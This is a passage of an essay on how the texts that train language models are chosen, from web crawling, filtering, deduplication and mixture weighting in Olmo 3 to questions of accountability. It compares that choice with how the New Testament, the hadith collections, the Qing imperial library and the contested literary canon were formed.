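# Choosing the texts that train AI models: inclusion criteria, their effects, and who should answer for them

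## What is a training corpus, and where in its making does someone choose?

A training corpus is the collection of texts from which a language model learns. The model is a program that predicts how a text continues. During training, it processes the corpus as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal settings to make the right token a little more likely. Large corpora run to trillions of tokens, far more than anyone could read, so people choose the texts indirectly. They write rules, train small programs to score documents, and set how heavily each source counts. Software then applies those decisions to billions of documents.

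Earlier models needed little of this. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned from English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3 billion tokens in total. Held says in the Stanford lecture *Data, Data, and Data* that nobody filtered either source, because the developers assumed both were good. Common Crawl, the public web archive that many developers now use, holds roughly 100 trillion tokens, and Held says of a random sample that "most of it is garbage (or worse)".

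So someone has to choose the texts. If that choice affects a model's later output and behavior, what standards should people use to make it, and who should answer for the result? Researchers have tested whether the choice has this effect.

### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages and choose texts separately for each one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Midtraining is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses less data, chosen more carefully. Fine-tuning, also called post-training, comes last. It uses small sets of chosen or specially written examples to shape how the model behaves, for instance by training it to answer a question instead of continuing with more questions.

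The Allen Institute for AI published the data and code for every stage of training its Olmo 3 models, so they give a sense of how much text each stage uses. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and then 100 billion of midtraining, a ratio of about 59 to 1. Training the models to handle long documents took another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the size of the model.

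The middle stage, midtraining, is the least clearly defined. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and posttraining whose data are more specialised than the general corpus. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, define it by its purpose, which is to link the other two stages and strengthen particular abilities such as mathematics, coding and reasoning.

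### From the web to a pool of documents

The choosing starts with the crawler, the program that visits web pages and stores copies of them. Common Crawl, a small nonprofit, has archived the web since 2008. Its archive for October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages, which are a sample of the web. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, quotes the organisation's main crawl engineer, who calls the idea that the archive contains the entire web "absolutely not true".

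Links between sites determine much of what Common Crawl collects. In *Mixture of questions* (2023), a thread on the project's mailing list, Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl explained that each domain is ranked by harmonic centrality, a measure of how few link hops separate it from all other domains. This rank sets how many of the domain's pages the crawler samples, so a site that few others link to will tend to contribute few pages. Common Crawl notes that the most prominent sites also contribute fewer pages than their rank suggests, because the crawler tries not to overload servers and obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner tells crawlers where they may go. The crawler also returns less and less often to pages that never change. No later filter can restore a page that the crawler never fetched, even though none of these rules is based on merit. Baack (2024) argues in *A Critical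 Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* that model builders seem to have given this selection little thought.

The next step is text extraction, in which a program separates a web page's main text from its menus, advertisements and layout code. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran the same pages through three common extractors and applied identical filters to the output. Of the pages that survived, only 39% did so with more than one extractor. The other 61% survived with just one, so their inclusion depended on which extractor the developer used. Scores on standard language tests barely differed between extractors, which helps to explain why developers had chosen them for speed or for the number of tokens they yielded.

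On questions about Wikipedia tables, however, models trained on table-heavy pages scored 11.9 when the extractor resiliparse had prepared those pages, against 3.7 and 1.6 with the other two extractors. The lowest score came with jusText, which generally deletes tables. A developer who chooses jusText for its yield also decides, probably without meaning to, that the model will see few tables.

Language detection comes next in most pipelines, though the order varies. A small classifier predicts each document's language, and the developer keeps the documents in the languages they want. For Olmo 3, that was only English.

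Heuristic filters are fixed rules that remove documents automatically. They include blocklists of spam and adult addresses, and limits on length, repetition and the share of symbols. Every such rule needs a threshold, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *CuraWeb* how much that choice can affect what is kept. Their corpus, from the Chinese company Meituan, had 39.1 billion documents before these rules were applied. The usual rules would have kept 12.7 billion. The team kept 34.2 billion by dropping five rules, loosening three and exempting pages on mathematics, science and code from all of them. One of the loosened rules removes pages with too low a share of letters, and at its usual setting it had been removing pages full of formulas.

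A quality classifier then scores each remaining document by how similar it is to a reference set, a collection of texts that someone has labelled good. Developers drop the low-scoring documents or give them less weight.

Even deduplication, the removal of repeated text, involves judgement. Crawlers revisit sites and sites copy each other, so the same text turns up many times. In the Olmo 3 web data, removing exact copies cut 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies cut those to 9.8 billion. From each cluster of near-copies, Ettinger and colleagues kept the most recently crawled version, so a later edition replaces an earlier one. They also note that text with many copies tends to be somewhat better than text with few, and that their procedure discards this signal. They accepted the loss because they planned to reintroduce repetition later, in a way they controlled.

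### One sample through the funnel

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measured how much text such steps remove. It applied the published filters of two well-known corpora to a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. RefinedWeb filters text with rules. DCLM-Baseline takes text that has passed those rules, removes duplicates and then applies a quality classifier.

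| Applied to the whole sample | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| English filter alone | 28.2% |
| Repetition filter alone | 45.3% |
| Common-word filter alone | 50.4% |
| All RefinedWeb rules together | 13% |
| Full DCLM-Baseline pipeline | 2.1% |

All five figures are shares of the same sample. The top three come from separate tests, each applying one filter to unfiltered text, so they are not successive steps. The filters overlap a good deal. If the first three acted independently, together they would leave about 6% of the sample, but the complete set of rules, which includes those three and others, leaves 13%. For example, the common-word filter requires at least two occurrences of words like "the" and "with", so it removes much of the text that the English filter would also remove.

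The rules reduce the sample from 670 million tokens to roughly 87 million. Deduplication and the quality classifier then remove roughly five sixths of the text that passed every rule, leaving about 14 million tokens, or about 2% of the original. On the whole of Common Crawl, the DCLM-Baseline pipeline keeps only around 1%. Duplicates probably explain part of the difference, because their share grows with the size of the sample.

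Olmo 3's makers began with 252.6 billion web documents. Applying the rules cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates cut them to 9.7 billion. Some 3.15 billion, about one in eighty of the original documents, contributed at least one token to the final training mix. Many of the others were copies, so the share of distinct writing lost is smaller than that ratio suggests.

### How much each text counts

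The influence of a document that survives all this still depends on how many tokens developers take from each source. They can also give some texts more weight by repeating them or adding more of their kind, which they call upsampling. The Olmo 3 team had 137 billion tokens of program code in its pool and trained on 409 billion, so the average piece of code appeared about three times. Web pages on mathematics went from 34.1 billion tokens to 152 billion. General web text shrank from 8.14 trillion to 4.51 trillion. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks, which developers in BERT's time had treated as examples of good text, fell from 3.69 billion to 2.51 billion.

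The team sorted the web text into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 tiers by quality score, then used a curve to set how many times each tier would be repeated. In the example that Ettinger and colleagues give, the bottom 40% of documents appear zero times and the top 5% appear seven times. If everything in between appears once, the top 5% supplies 35 parts in 90, or nearly two fifths, of the web text the model trains on. An ordinary filter is a special case of such a curve, in which documents below a threshold appear zero times and the rest appear once.

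The Olmo team derived the weights mostly from tests. It trained many very small models, each on a different mixture, and scored them on a set of benchmark tasks. It then fitted a statistical model to predict the scores of untried mixtures and searched for the one with the best predicted average, subject to a cap on repetition. The winning mixture heavily favoured science, mathematics and software. When the team switched to test sets that stressed question answering, mathematics or coding, the procedure produced mixtures that favoured those abilities. Whoever chooses the tests is therefore indirectly choosing texts. The team fixed other proportions directly, such as one quarter code to three quarters web text while it tuned the balance between programming languages.

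Choosing a mix can mean leaving out good documents, and the trade-offs can be steep. For midtraining, the team tried one 100-billion-token mix without mathematics, code or worked reasoning, and another with plenty of all three but no question-and-answer or instruction data. The first averaged 27.5 in mathematics and the second 60.8. On multiple-choice questions outside science and mathematics, the first scored higher, 78.1 to 69.6. The final mix came close to the better score in both areas, though it was a few points lower in mathematics.

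### Writing the examples

Fine-tuning differs in that developers often commission new texts. Held describes researchers recasting existing tasks as instructions with answers. Others picked examples by hand, as with the 1,000 in LIMA, or had a stronger model write them, as with Alpaca, whose 52,000 examples came from an OpenAI model. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 include questions with long worked reasoning and pairs of better and worse answers.

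People often label or rank such answers, and the model is trained to produce the kinds of answers they rate highly. These annotators seldom set the standard they apply. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that the project managers or clients who hold power over annotators often choose the values.

Developers now also use material of this sort earlier in training. About 6% of the Olmo 3 midtraining tokens are instruction examples and about 8% are worked reasoning. More than half of the tokens in that stage are labeled "synthetic", which mostly means that another model wrote or rewrote them.

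### Explicit and implicit criteria

An inclusion criterion is a standard that determines whether a text enters a corpus. Olmo 3 has both explicit and implicit criteria. A criterion is explicit if someone has written it down with its reason, and implicit if it exists only in what a filter does.

The explicit one concerns personal information in the 238 million PDF files the team had collected. Deleting every file that links a name to an employer would have removed conference papers as well as bank statements, so the team asked of each kind of document, "is this document type intended for public dissemination?" Human annotators identified the kinds that were not, and two models used those findings to filter the files, removing 4.9% of those then in the pool. One can disagree with that rule, or accept it and argue that the models misapplied it to a particular file.

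The quality classifier for the web text, by contrast, uses a reference set of chatbot conversations, instructions, and ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Its negative examples are a sample of ordinary web text. In effect, the classifier gives higher scores to writing that resembles a helpful answer. Ettinger and colleagues name the reference set and the earlier pipeline whose practice they follow, but readers have to infer the standard from the examples. Ziems and colleagues list defining quality filters as one of the ways developers' values implicitly enter a model.

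The unwritten standard had a much wider reach, because the Olmo 3 classifier ranked all 9.7 billion web documents. Anyone can download the classifier and run a page through it, but it returns only a number, with no reason that the page's author could dispute.

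## How did religious and imperial authorities decide which texts to keep?

Churches, scholars and governments were selecting texts long before AI models existed, and some of them recorded their reasons. They judged texts by origin (who wrote a text and how it reached its readers), content (its teaching, accuracy or style) and use (who already reads, quotes or relies on it). Although Common Crawl doesn't describe it this way, its ranking of websites by their links is a criterion of use.

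A canon is a body of texts that a community or institution treats as authoritative or most worth studying. The New Testament is a canon, as are the two most respected collections of reports about Muhammad. The third case here, an eighteenth-century Chinese imperial library, is a canon only in a looser sense, but its editors left an unusually full record of the texts they rejected, and officials destroyed books during the same project.

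### The New Testament

For most churches the New Testament consists of 27 writings. Early congregations read Christian texts aloud at services, and the first lists, which mostly set out what to read there, differed from place to place. Around 140 the Christian teacher Marcion accepted only an altered Gospel of Luke and ten letters of Paul. The Muratorian fragment, a Latin list that many scholars date to the late second century and some to the fourth, includes four gospels but omits Hebrews, James and both letters of Peter. Its unknown author accepts an Apocalypse of Peter that no church now counts as scripture. He says the *Shepherd*, a popular book of visions, does not belong with the apostles' writings because a Roman Christian had written it too recently.

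Churchmen appealed to much the same tests over the following centuries. A book should come from an apostle or an apostle's close associate, agree with accepted teaching, and already be in use in churches in many places. Eusebius, bishop of Caesarea in Palestine, made the most careful early classification in *The Church History of Eusebius*, which he wrote in the early fourth century.

| Eusebius's class | Books he puts there |
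|---|---|
| Accepted | The four gospels, Acts, Paul's letters, 1 John, 1 Peter and perhaps Revelation |
| Disputed, though many recognise them | James, Jude, 2 Peter, 2 and 3 John |
| Rejected | Acts of Paul, the *Shepherd*, Apocalypse of Peter, Letter of Barnabas, Teachings of the Apostles, perhaps Revelation; some add the Gospel according to the Hebrews |
| Heretical | Gospels of Peter, Thomas and Matthias; Acts of Andrew and of John |

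Eusebius lists Revelation twice because opinion on it was split. He keeps the "rejected" books apart from the heretical ones because they were respectable and some churches had used them. He makes three arguments against the heretical books, based on use, origin and content: no writer in the church's line of teachers had thought them worth mentioning, their style suggested that the apostles hadn't written them, and their ideas conflicted with orthodoxy.

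Bishops, councils and churches drew up separate lists of Christian scripture, and the lists did not always agree. Athanasius, the bishop of Alexandria, listed the present 27 books of the New Testament in his Easter letter of 367, and North African councils at Hippo in 393 and Carthage in 397 approved the same list. But the standard Syriac translation of the fifth century left out five of those books, among them 2 Peter and Revelation. Martin Luther doubted Hebrews, James, Jude and Revelation, and he moved them to the end of his German New Testament and gave them no numbers. The Catholic Church made its list binding dogma only in 1546, at the Council of Trent. The Ethiopian Orthodox Church has a wider canon, and its broader form has 35 New Testament books because it includes works on church order.

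### Did the tests produce the list?

Historians disagree about how much the choice of books for the New Testament depended on set criteria. Some think church leaders chose the books by examining writings for apostolic origin and sound teaching. Others think congregations had already settled on most of the books by reading them, and bishops supplied the reasons afterwards.

Arthur Cushman McGiffert, who translated Eusebius in 1890, read the chapter in the second way. He argued in a note that Eusebius was writing as a historian and judged the church's books only by whether the orthodox churches accepted them. The classes would then record trends, with the disputed books gaining acceptance and the rejected ones losing it. Revelation fitted neither trend, since churches had long accepted it and the serious doubts were recent. That would explain why Eusebius placed it in both the top class and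 the rejected class, but never among the disputed books in between.

Hebrews is a good test because it names no author. Eusebius counts it among Paul's fourteen "well known and undisputed" letters, but admits that some had rejected it because the church of Rome did not think Paul wrote it. He also quotes Origen, a third-century scholar, who thought that the ideas were Paul's but the wording was someone else's. Origen said that only God knew who actually wrote it. He still approved of churches that attributed it to Paul, because he thought earlier generations must have had some reason for handing it down under Paul's name.

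In Rome, the test of origin counted against the Letter to the Hebrews because its author was in doubt, but it did not decide the outcome. Around 414 the Bible translator Jerome wrote that it made no difference whose letter it was, since the churches read it every day.

The inclusion of 2 Peter is harder to explain if a text's origin decided whether it was kept. Eusebius recognized only one letter as genuinely Peter's and said that the second did not belong to the canon, though many readers had found it useful and had used it alongside the other scriptures. Within a few decades, Athanasius included it in his list, and no new evidence about its author had emerged to explain the change. Most modern scholars think that Peter did not write it.

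The test of origin seems to have worked better for keeping books out than for letting them in. The Letter of Barnabas was left out even though it was old and orthodox and early writers had quoted it. Its supposed author was a companion of Paul, which McGiffert thinks would have been close enough to an apostle, so he infers that people must have doubted that Barnabas wrote it. The four gospels and most of Paul's letters were already so widely used by the late second century that a formal test could do little more than confirm that use. The tests probably mattered most for books with some readers and an uncertain author, and even then long use could outweigh a doubtful origin.

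Claims about which texts earlier writers had used could also be wrong. Eusebius wrote that no church writer, ancient or modern, had drawn on the Apocalypse of Peter. Later in the same history, he reports that Clement of Alexandria had commented on it.

### Grading the chain: the hadith collections

Muslim scholars had far more material to sort, and they developed a more technical test of origin. A hadith is a report that Muhammad said or did something, or that he let something happen without objecting. For most of Islamic history, these reports have been a source of law and practice alongside the Qur'an. Each consists of a text and a chain of transmitters (*isnad*) that records who heard it from whom.

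*Juynbolliana, Gradualism, the Big Bang, and Hadîth Study in the Twenty-First Century*, Reinhart's 2010 review of hadith research, gives the example of a report about the hardships of travel. In it, the Prophet's companion Abu Hurayra passes the Prophet's words to Abu Salih Dhakwan, who passes them to Sumayy, who passes them to the jurist Malik ibn Anas, who writes them down. Critics asked when each man lived and where he travelled, to work out whether he could have met the next. They also asked whether he had a good memory, good hearing, a sound character and acceptable theology. They collected the answers in biographical dictionaries.

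In the definition that later became standard, a report is "sound" (*sahih*) if its chain has no gaps, every transmitter is upright and accurate, and the report has no hidden flaw and does not conflict with better-attested versions. The grade depends on the weakest link in the chain, so one transmitter with a somewhat weaker memory lowers it to "fair", and one gap or unreliable transmitter lowers it to "weak". Critics called a report "forged" if they concluded that someone had made it up.

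Around the ninth century, scholars in Khorasan and Transoxania, in the north-east of the Islamic world, began to compile books containing only sound reports. Al-Bukhari (died 870) and Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj (died 875) compiled the two that became canonical. According to the usual account, al-Bukhari wanted evidence that neighbouring transmitters had met, while Muslim was satisfied if they had lived at the same time and could have met.

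Modern scholars have serious doubts about how much such chains prove. Almost every report in the six most respected Sunni collections goes back to a single companion, who usually told it to a single successor; the chain branches only later. Reinhart finds this hard to explain if the events happened in public. He also notes that scholars credited Abu Hurayra with 5,374 reports and Ali, the Prophet's cousin and son-in-law, with only 536. Joseph Schacht, a twentieth-century historian of Islamic law, argued that chains "grew backwards". If one version of a saying stopped at al-Hasan al-Basri, who died in 728, and another continued from him to the Prophet, Schacht took the shorter chain to be older, because a saying carried more weight once someone had linked it to Muhammad. Later specialists have rejected much of what Schacht built on this, including his claim of mass forgery. But his point about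 incentives holds for any test of origin, because once scholars demand a certain kind of pedigree, people have a reason to supply one. Reinhart says many reports that had failed the new standard later acquired chains good enough for other compilers to include them.

Critics also judged content more often than they admitted. *How We Know Early Ḥadīth Critics Did Matn Criticism* (Brown, 2008) documents cases from the ninth and tenth centuries in which critics rejected a report explicitly because of its meaning (*matn* is the Arabic word for the text of a report). Western scholars had long believed that the early critics looked only at the chain and would pass even a crude anachronism if the transmitters were sound. Brown also found that many reports in early books on unreliable transmitters appear in later books of forged hadith, whose compilers openly stated their objections to content. He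 concludes that the early critics often began from an unacceptable text and expressed the objection as a fault in the chain. He thinks they did this deliberately, as a defence against rationalist opponents, because admitting that they weighed meanings would have conceded that reason could judge a report.

The overlap is indirect evidence, since a bad transmitter may have passed on many absurd reports. The explicit cases are stronger evidence, and they are enough to show that a selector's published criterion can differ from the one actually used.

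### How two books became canonical

No council approved the hadith collections of al-Bukhari and Muslim. Jonathan Brown, who also wrote the 2008 article, traced how they became canonical in a 2007 book, *The Canonization of al-Bukhari and Muslim*, and Reinhart sets out its argument at length. The earliest sources do not rank either compiler above his peers. Some rankings of the great scholars of their time omit them, and many contemporaries thought al-Bukhari's theology suspect.

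The first sign that al-Bukhari's and Muslim's collections had special status was a kind of book called the *mustakhraj*. Its compiler took the reports in one of the collections and supplied his own chain of transmission for each, joining the original chain at the generation of al-Bukhari's or Muslim's teachers. This showed his learning and endorsed their choice of reports. Other scholars wrote indexes, lists of flaws, and supplements of reports that met the two men's standards but had been left out. Brown dated these works to trace the collections' reputation from Nishapur and Jurjan, in Iran, to Baghdad. Many of the scholars who promoted the collections belonged to the Shafi'i school of law. They wanted a fixed stock of reliable reports to use against the rival Hanafi school, which relied more on the jurist's own reasoning.

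By about 1000, scholars disagreed about what was canonical. The Mu'tazila, a rationalist school of theology, argued that scholars had now recorded all the sound reports and that these numbered no more than ten thousand, roughly the number in the two books. Everything else would then be open to reasoning. Al-Hakim al-Naysaburi (died 1014), the books' chief promoter, replied that the authority lay in the two men's standards, so any other report that met them also counted. He compiled a large supplement on this basis but, as Reinhart notes, applied the standards far more loosely than either man had.

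Later jurists could win an argument by pointing out that al-Bukhari or Muslim had included a report, without checking its chain of transmission again. Specialists still criticised individual reports in both books. In the eighteenth century the Yemeni scholar al-San'ani wanted every report re-examined, while Shah Wali Allah in India declared that anyone who disparaged the two books had left the Muslim community.

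Other collections of sound reports appeared both before and after these two books, and Brown explains how the books became canonical better than he explains why it was these two. Reinhart suspects that the demand for a canon made them special, more than anything in their contents. As with 2 Peter, the community's reliance on the books came to support their authority, whatever test had first let them in.

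### The Qing imperial library

In 1772 the Qianlong Emperor ordered the compilation of the Siku Quanshu, or Complete Library of the Four Treasuries, which covered classics, histories, philosophy and literature. According to Taiwan Review's *The Literary Way to Retribution* (1986), he issued an edict ordering officials throughout China to collect all important books and prepare a catalogue listing each one's date, author and main themes.

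Few owners sent anything at first, because the state had a record of prosecuting people for what they wrote. The emperor then promised to return the books and not to punish owners for hostile passages in them. Between four and five thousand books arrived in less than three months. More than 361 scholars reviewed them under two chief editors, Ji Yun and Lu Xixiong, and about 3,800 scribes copied the chosen works. The emperor read many of them himself, and his comments influenced what the editors thought suitable.

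The editors used both scholarly and political standards. They favoured "Han learning", a movement that valued close study of old texts and evidence. When they could not verify local records against central government files, they often listed only the titles. Officials meanwhile looked for anything hostile to the Manchus, the ruling dynasty's ethnic group.

| What happened to the works | Usual count | Entry in the catalogue |
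|---|---|---|
| Scribes copied them in full | 3,461 | A full notice |
| Editors described but did not copy them | 6,793 | A shorter notice |
| Officials banned them and ordered their destruction | Almost 3,000 | None |

Sources differ on how many works the scribes copied. Indiana University Libraries' *Siku Quanshu Online* gives 3,460 for the Wenyuange copy, the set behind a modern digital edition, while some historians give 3,593. The scribes produced seven sets by hand, and editors withdrew a few works late on, so small differences between the sets are to be expected. The larger gap of about 130 titles probably depends on whether one counts the parts of a compound work separately. The first two rows of the table add up to 10,254 catalogue entries. Some publications give a total of 10,680, which doesn't match either count of copied works plus the 6,793 works that were catalogued but not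 copied. On any of these figures, the scribes copied about a third of the works in the catalogue.

Completion dates vary for a similar reason. Some accounts date the project's completion to 1782, around the time the first set was ready. *Badly Wanted, but Not for Reading* (Wang, 2007) gives 1787, by which time the scribes had finished all seven sets.

One count gives 2,855 banned titles, and the editors altered or cut another four or five hundred. Officials had orders to destroy every copy of a banned work they could find, but they did not find them all. Some historians hold that most of the banned works survive, and that most of the Chinese books lost in this period were never banned.

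Historians also disagree about the collection's purpose. L. Carrington Goodrich, writing in the 1930s, treated it as an instrument of censorship. R. Kent Guy argued in 1987 that it began as a scholarly project and that censorship developed alongside it as scholars, officials and the court pursued their separate interests. The slow start and the emperor's reassurances fit either account, since he would have needed book owners' trust whether he meant to collect or to censor. In either case, the search for books worth keeping also brought dangerous books to officials' attention. Lin's *Into Buddhism yet Hardly Escape* recounts one such case, which began in 1775. Officials collecting for the library prosecuted Jinshi Dangui, a former Ming official turned monk who had been dead for 95 years, for unflattering writings about the early Qing.

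### Keeping a record of what was left out

A later reader who thinks the Siku editors undervalued a local history can look it up in their catalogue among the 6,793 works they passed over, read the notice and dispute the judgement. The banned works have no entry, so a reader cannot tell from the catalogue that they existed. The government issued separate lists of banned books, but officials used those to find and confiscate copies.

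Hadith scholars also kept records of what they rejected, and theirs included the reasons. Al-Bukhari wrote a book on weak transmitters. From about the eleventh century, others compiled forged reports so that a preacher who came across one could learn what was wrong with it. Because the evidence was public, al-San'ani could call for a fresh examination nine centuries after al-Bukhari, and modern historians can check the critics' work for consistency, as Brown did.

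Eusebius recorded less, but his lists preserved the titles of books that later disappeared. When books were copied by hand, a text could be lost without anyone burning it if people stopped copying it, and few people copied books that churches no longer read. The Gospel according to the Hebrews survives only in fragments. The Teachings of the Apostles disappeared until 1873, when Philotheos Bryennios, a Greek bishop, found a manuscript in Constantinople. Scholars already knew the title from Eusebius, who had put it among the rejected books, and from Athanasius, who had recommended it for people preparing for baptism. Athanasius's recommendation shows that a book excluded from scripture could still have a recognised purpose.

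A quality classifier gives a web page only a score, which is less informative than these records. But removing a page from a corpus leaves it on the web. As long as other people keep copies, the developer's decision is much closer to leaving a book out of the canon than to the Qing bans.

### Where the comparison fails

The most obvious difference between these collections and AI training data is size. The New Testament has only 27 books, few enough for a churchgoer to recite their names. The Siku Quanshu has somewhere between 800 million and a billion characters, but the longest Olmo 3 pretraining run used about six or seven thousand times as much text, counting each character as roughly one token. The Qing catalogue has about 28 entries for each of its 361 scholars, which one person could read and think about over ten years. No staff could write entries for billions of web pages. A rule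 requiring developers to justify every inclusion individually, as the old authorities sometimes did, is therefore infeasible for pretraining, although it may be feasible for the smaller sets of examples used in fine-tuning.

A canon is also a public list. Christians who disagreed with Athanasius knew which books he had listed. Most people who use a language model have no list of the texts it was trained on, and such a list would be too long for them to read.

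The third difference is that a text gains no authority by being included in a training corpus, so calling the corpus a canon would be misleading if it suggested otherwise. Believers read canonical texts as authoritative, quote them by name and argue over their interpretation. A developer who puts a forum post into a corpus does not vouch for it, and may include false or hateful text so that the model can recognise it. The model's users never see the post, and its influence mixes with that of billions of other texts, in proportions that depend partly on upsampling, so a text can be in the corpus and have almost no effect on the model. Only experiments on models can show whether the selection as a whole shapes a model's values, as scripture is supposed to shape a believer's.

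## What did the dispute over the literary canon and the practice of libraries show?

In the 1980s and 1990s, American academics and publishers argued in public over which works belonged in the literary canon. No council or emperor could settle the matter, so anyone who defended a list had to give reasons to colleagues, students and reporters who disagreed. Public librarians had faced similar complaints for decades, and many worked under written rules for choosing books and answering objections.

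### Adler's tests for a great book

Mortimer Adler, a philosopher, stated his criteria more plainly than most. He was editor-in-chief of the 1990 second edition of *Great Books of the Western World*, a set that Encyclopaedia Britannica had first published in 1952. The second edition contained 517 works by 130 authors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Curmudgeon Stands His Ground* (1990), the editors asked whether a work mattered to present-day readers, whether it was worth rereading, and whether it discussed enough of the ideas in Adler's *Syntopicon*, an index of the set under 102 headings.

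The new edition included women for the first time, but only four. It had no black authors and none from Asia, and *Don Quixote* was the only work in Spanish. Henry Louis Gates, a literary scholar then at Duke University, said nobody could deny with a straight face that W. E. B. Du Bois's *The Souls of Black Folk* met all three criteria. Adler answered that the editors had also left out white scholars of equal eminence. *Du Bois and the Boys' Club of the 'Great Books'* (Farrell, 1992) reports that he also said Du Bois's best book was his autobiography and that it fell short. Adler did not apply his criteria to *The Souls of Black Folk* in either answer.

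Adler had a better reply about Asia. In *Multiculturalism*, an essay reprinted in 2016, he argued that Western authors had carried on a single conversation for twenty-five centuries, and that Asian traditions had great books of their own but took no part in it. One can accept that limit for a set with "Western" in its title, but it doesn't explain why the set left out Du Bois, an American who had studied at Harvard and Berlin.

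Adler also reported 90% agreement among his editors and advisers. That suggests they shared a standard, though people with similar educations may also share blind spots. The 1990 advisers were more varied than the first board and included scholars from Ghana and Japan. But Adler's staff had drawn up the 102 ideas in the 1940s, while indexing the first edition, so a new book did well on that test if it discussed the same ideas as the books already in the set. A quality classifier is circular in a similar way, because it favors text that resembles its reference set.

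Personal taste also influenced the selection. Adler admitted that the first edition included the novelist Laurence Sterne because its chief editor, Robert Hutchins, was fond of him. The new board removed Sterne.

### What Stanford changed

From 1980, Stanford University required freshmen to take a course called Western Culture, with 15 common readings, nearly all European. The Black Student Union led the campaign against it. The Stanford Daily's *The IHUM epic* recounts that the union's chairman, Bill King, told the Faculty Senate that the course "hurts people mentally and emotionally". In a 1986 speech, which Education Week printed as *Inventing a 'New Model' For Shared-Culture Study* (1988), Carolyn Lougee, the dean of undergraduate studies, had denied that such courses were a "timeless, eternal distillate of human wisdom" and pointed out that universities had invented them only about 50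 years earlier.

The historian Carl Degler replied that Americans had drawn their language, laws and religions overwhelmingly from Europe. King argued that the West itself had international origins. Both could be right, since Degler was talking about the origins of American institutions and King about the origins of European ones.

In March 1988 Stanford's Faculty Senate voted 23 to 20 to keep some form of common reading list. Soon afterwards it approved a compromise, described in The Christian Science Monitor's *Stanford's core 'canon' debate ends in compromise*. The new course, Cultures, Ideas, and Values, cut the list from 15 to six: Plato, the Bible, Augustine, Machiavelli, Rousseau and Marx. Teachers also had to cover race, class, gender and at least one non-European culture, and the faculty would review the list every year.

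William Bennett, the US Secretary of Education, called the vote a capitulation to "pressure politics and intimidation" in *On Study of the West at Stanford* (1988). He had some grounds for alleging pressure. A local newspaper report reprinted in *Partisan Review* (1988) describes more than 200 students rallying outside the senate's meeting and planning to disrupt it if members blocked the vote.

But the Los Angeles Times' *Stanford Weathers the Storm* (1990) found that the old list, too, was at least partly the product of bargaining among departments, which used the course to attract students to their own subjects. The change was also smaller than either side had suggested. Seven of the eight versions of the course went on much as before, with some added readings, and only about 100 of 1,565 freshmen took the unorthodox eighth. By then the common readings had already changed, and they included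 a Renaissance dramatist, unlike the original six.

### Bloom and aesthetic strength

Harold Bloom, a critic at Yale, rejected any argument for the canon based on the values it taught. In *An Elegy for the Canon*, the opening chapter of his 1994 book *The Western Canon*, he wrote that a writer enters the canon only by aesthetic strength, a mixture of figurative language, originality, cognitive power, knowledge and exuberant diction. He pointed out that the *Iliad* glorifies victory in war and that Dostoevsky preached antisemitism. He thought people who read such books to form their morals would become "monsters of selfishness and exploitation".

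Bloom argued that readers need a canon to help them choose what to read, because life is short and each book they read takes the place of another. He proposed the same test as Adler, whether a work demands rereading.

Christianity Today's *Loose Canons* (1995) objected that a poet's thought cannot be separated from the poetry in this way, and that judging Emily Dickinson's achievement requires understanding what she believed about the world. Partisan Review (1996) pointed out that Bloom had called T. S. Eliot the most overrated of writers in 1977, but counted him as canonical in *The Western Canon*.

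The two verdicts can both be true, because Bloom included Eliot for his influence on a later poet, Hart Crane, and a writer can be both influential and overrated. But Adler had told the Los Angeles Times that "Being influential is not the mark of a great book", so the two best-known defenders of the Western canon disagreed about whether influence counts.

Bloom also conceded that canons always indirectly serve the interests of the wealthier classes. He thought this was unavoidable, since art needs money, and that it did not affect which works were strong. His opponents doubted that anyone could recognise a strong work without training that those classes had paid for.

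### Smith's question: good for what?

The literary theorist Barbara Herrnstein Smith (1983) denied that works have a fixed value that good critics detect. She took an example from Northrop Frye, a critic who wanted to rid criticism of value judgements but still wrote that any critic would find Milton more rewarding than Richard Blackmore, an epic poet of around 1700 whom few people now read. Smith objected that this depends on the critic's work, since someone studying how eighteenth-century readers ranked their poets would learn as much from Blackmore. She argued that critics like Frye, by treating the ranking as too obvious to discuss, confirmed whatever earlier authorities had decided.

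Smith disputed the usual view that time judges books impartially. She argued that people run the schools, publishing houses and libraries that keep a book in circulation, and that these institutions also shape the taste of the next generation of readers. In a passage reprinted in Morrissey's anthology *Debating the Canon* (2005), she likened the process to the survival of species.

Jerome McGann gave an example in the same issue of the journal *Critical Inquiry*. Victorian readers ranked Christina Rossetti among their most important living poets. Her religious verse drew on a movement that expected Christ to return soon. As that movement faded, critics from other wings of the church came to define good religious poetry, and her reputation fell although the poems were the same.

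Partisan Review (1989) countered that there have been very few such reversals. The count is hard to trust, because a book everyone has forgotten is unlikely to be in it. Still, readers in very different societies have admired Homer, and no single group's interests can explain that. Smith's theory can accommodate Homer by supposing that each age found its own use for him, but that flexibility makes it hard to refute.

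A writer in *Partisan Review* objected that Smith gave up her relativism as soon as she spoke of "standards". The objection works only if a standard has to hold for every purpose. But people can argue sensibly about which dictionary translators should buy, even if that dictionary is useless to poets. Charles Altieri, also writing in *Critical Inquiry*, accepted that judges have interests but held that some people understand theirs well enough to control them, and want to act for reasons they can answer for. If so, people who select texts can be held to a stated purpose even if they have interests. Smith's question also applies to filters that rank web pages as "high quality" without naming a use.

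### Guillory on schooling

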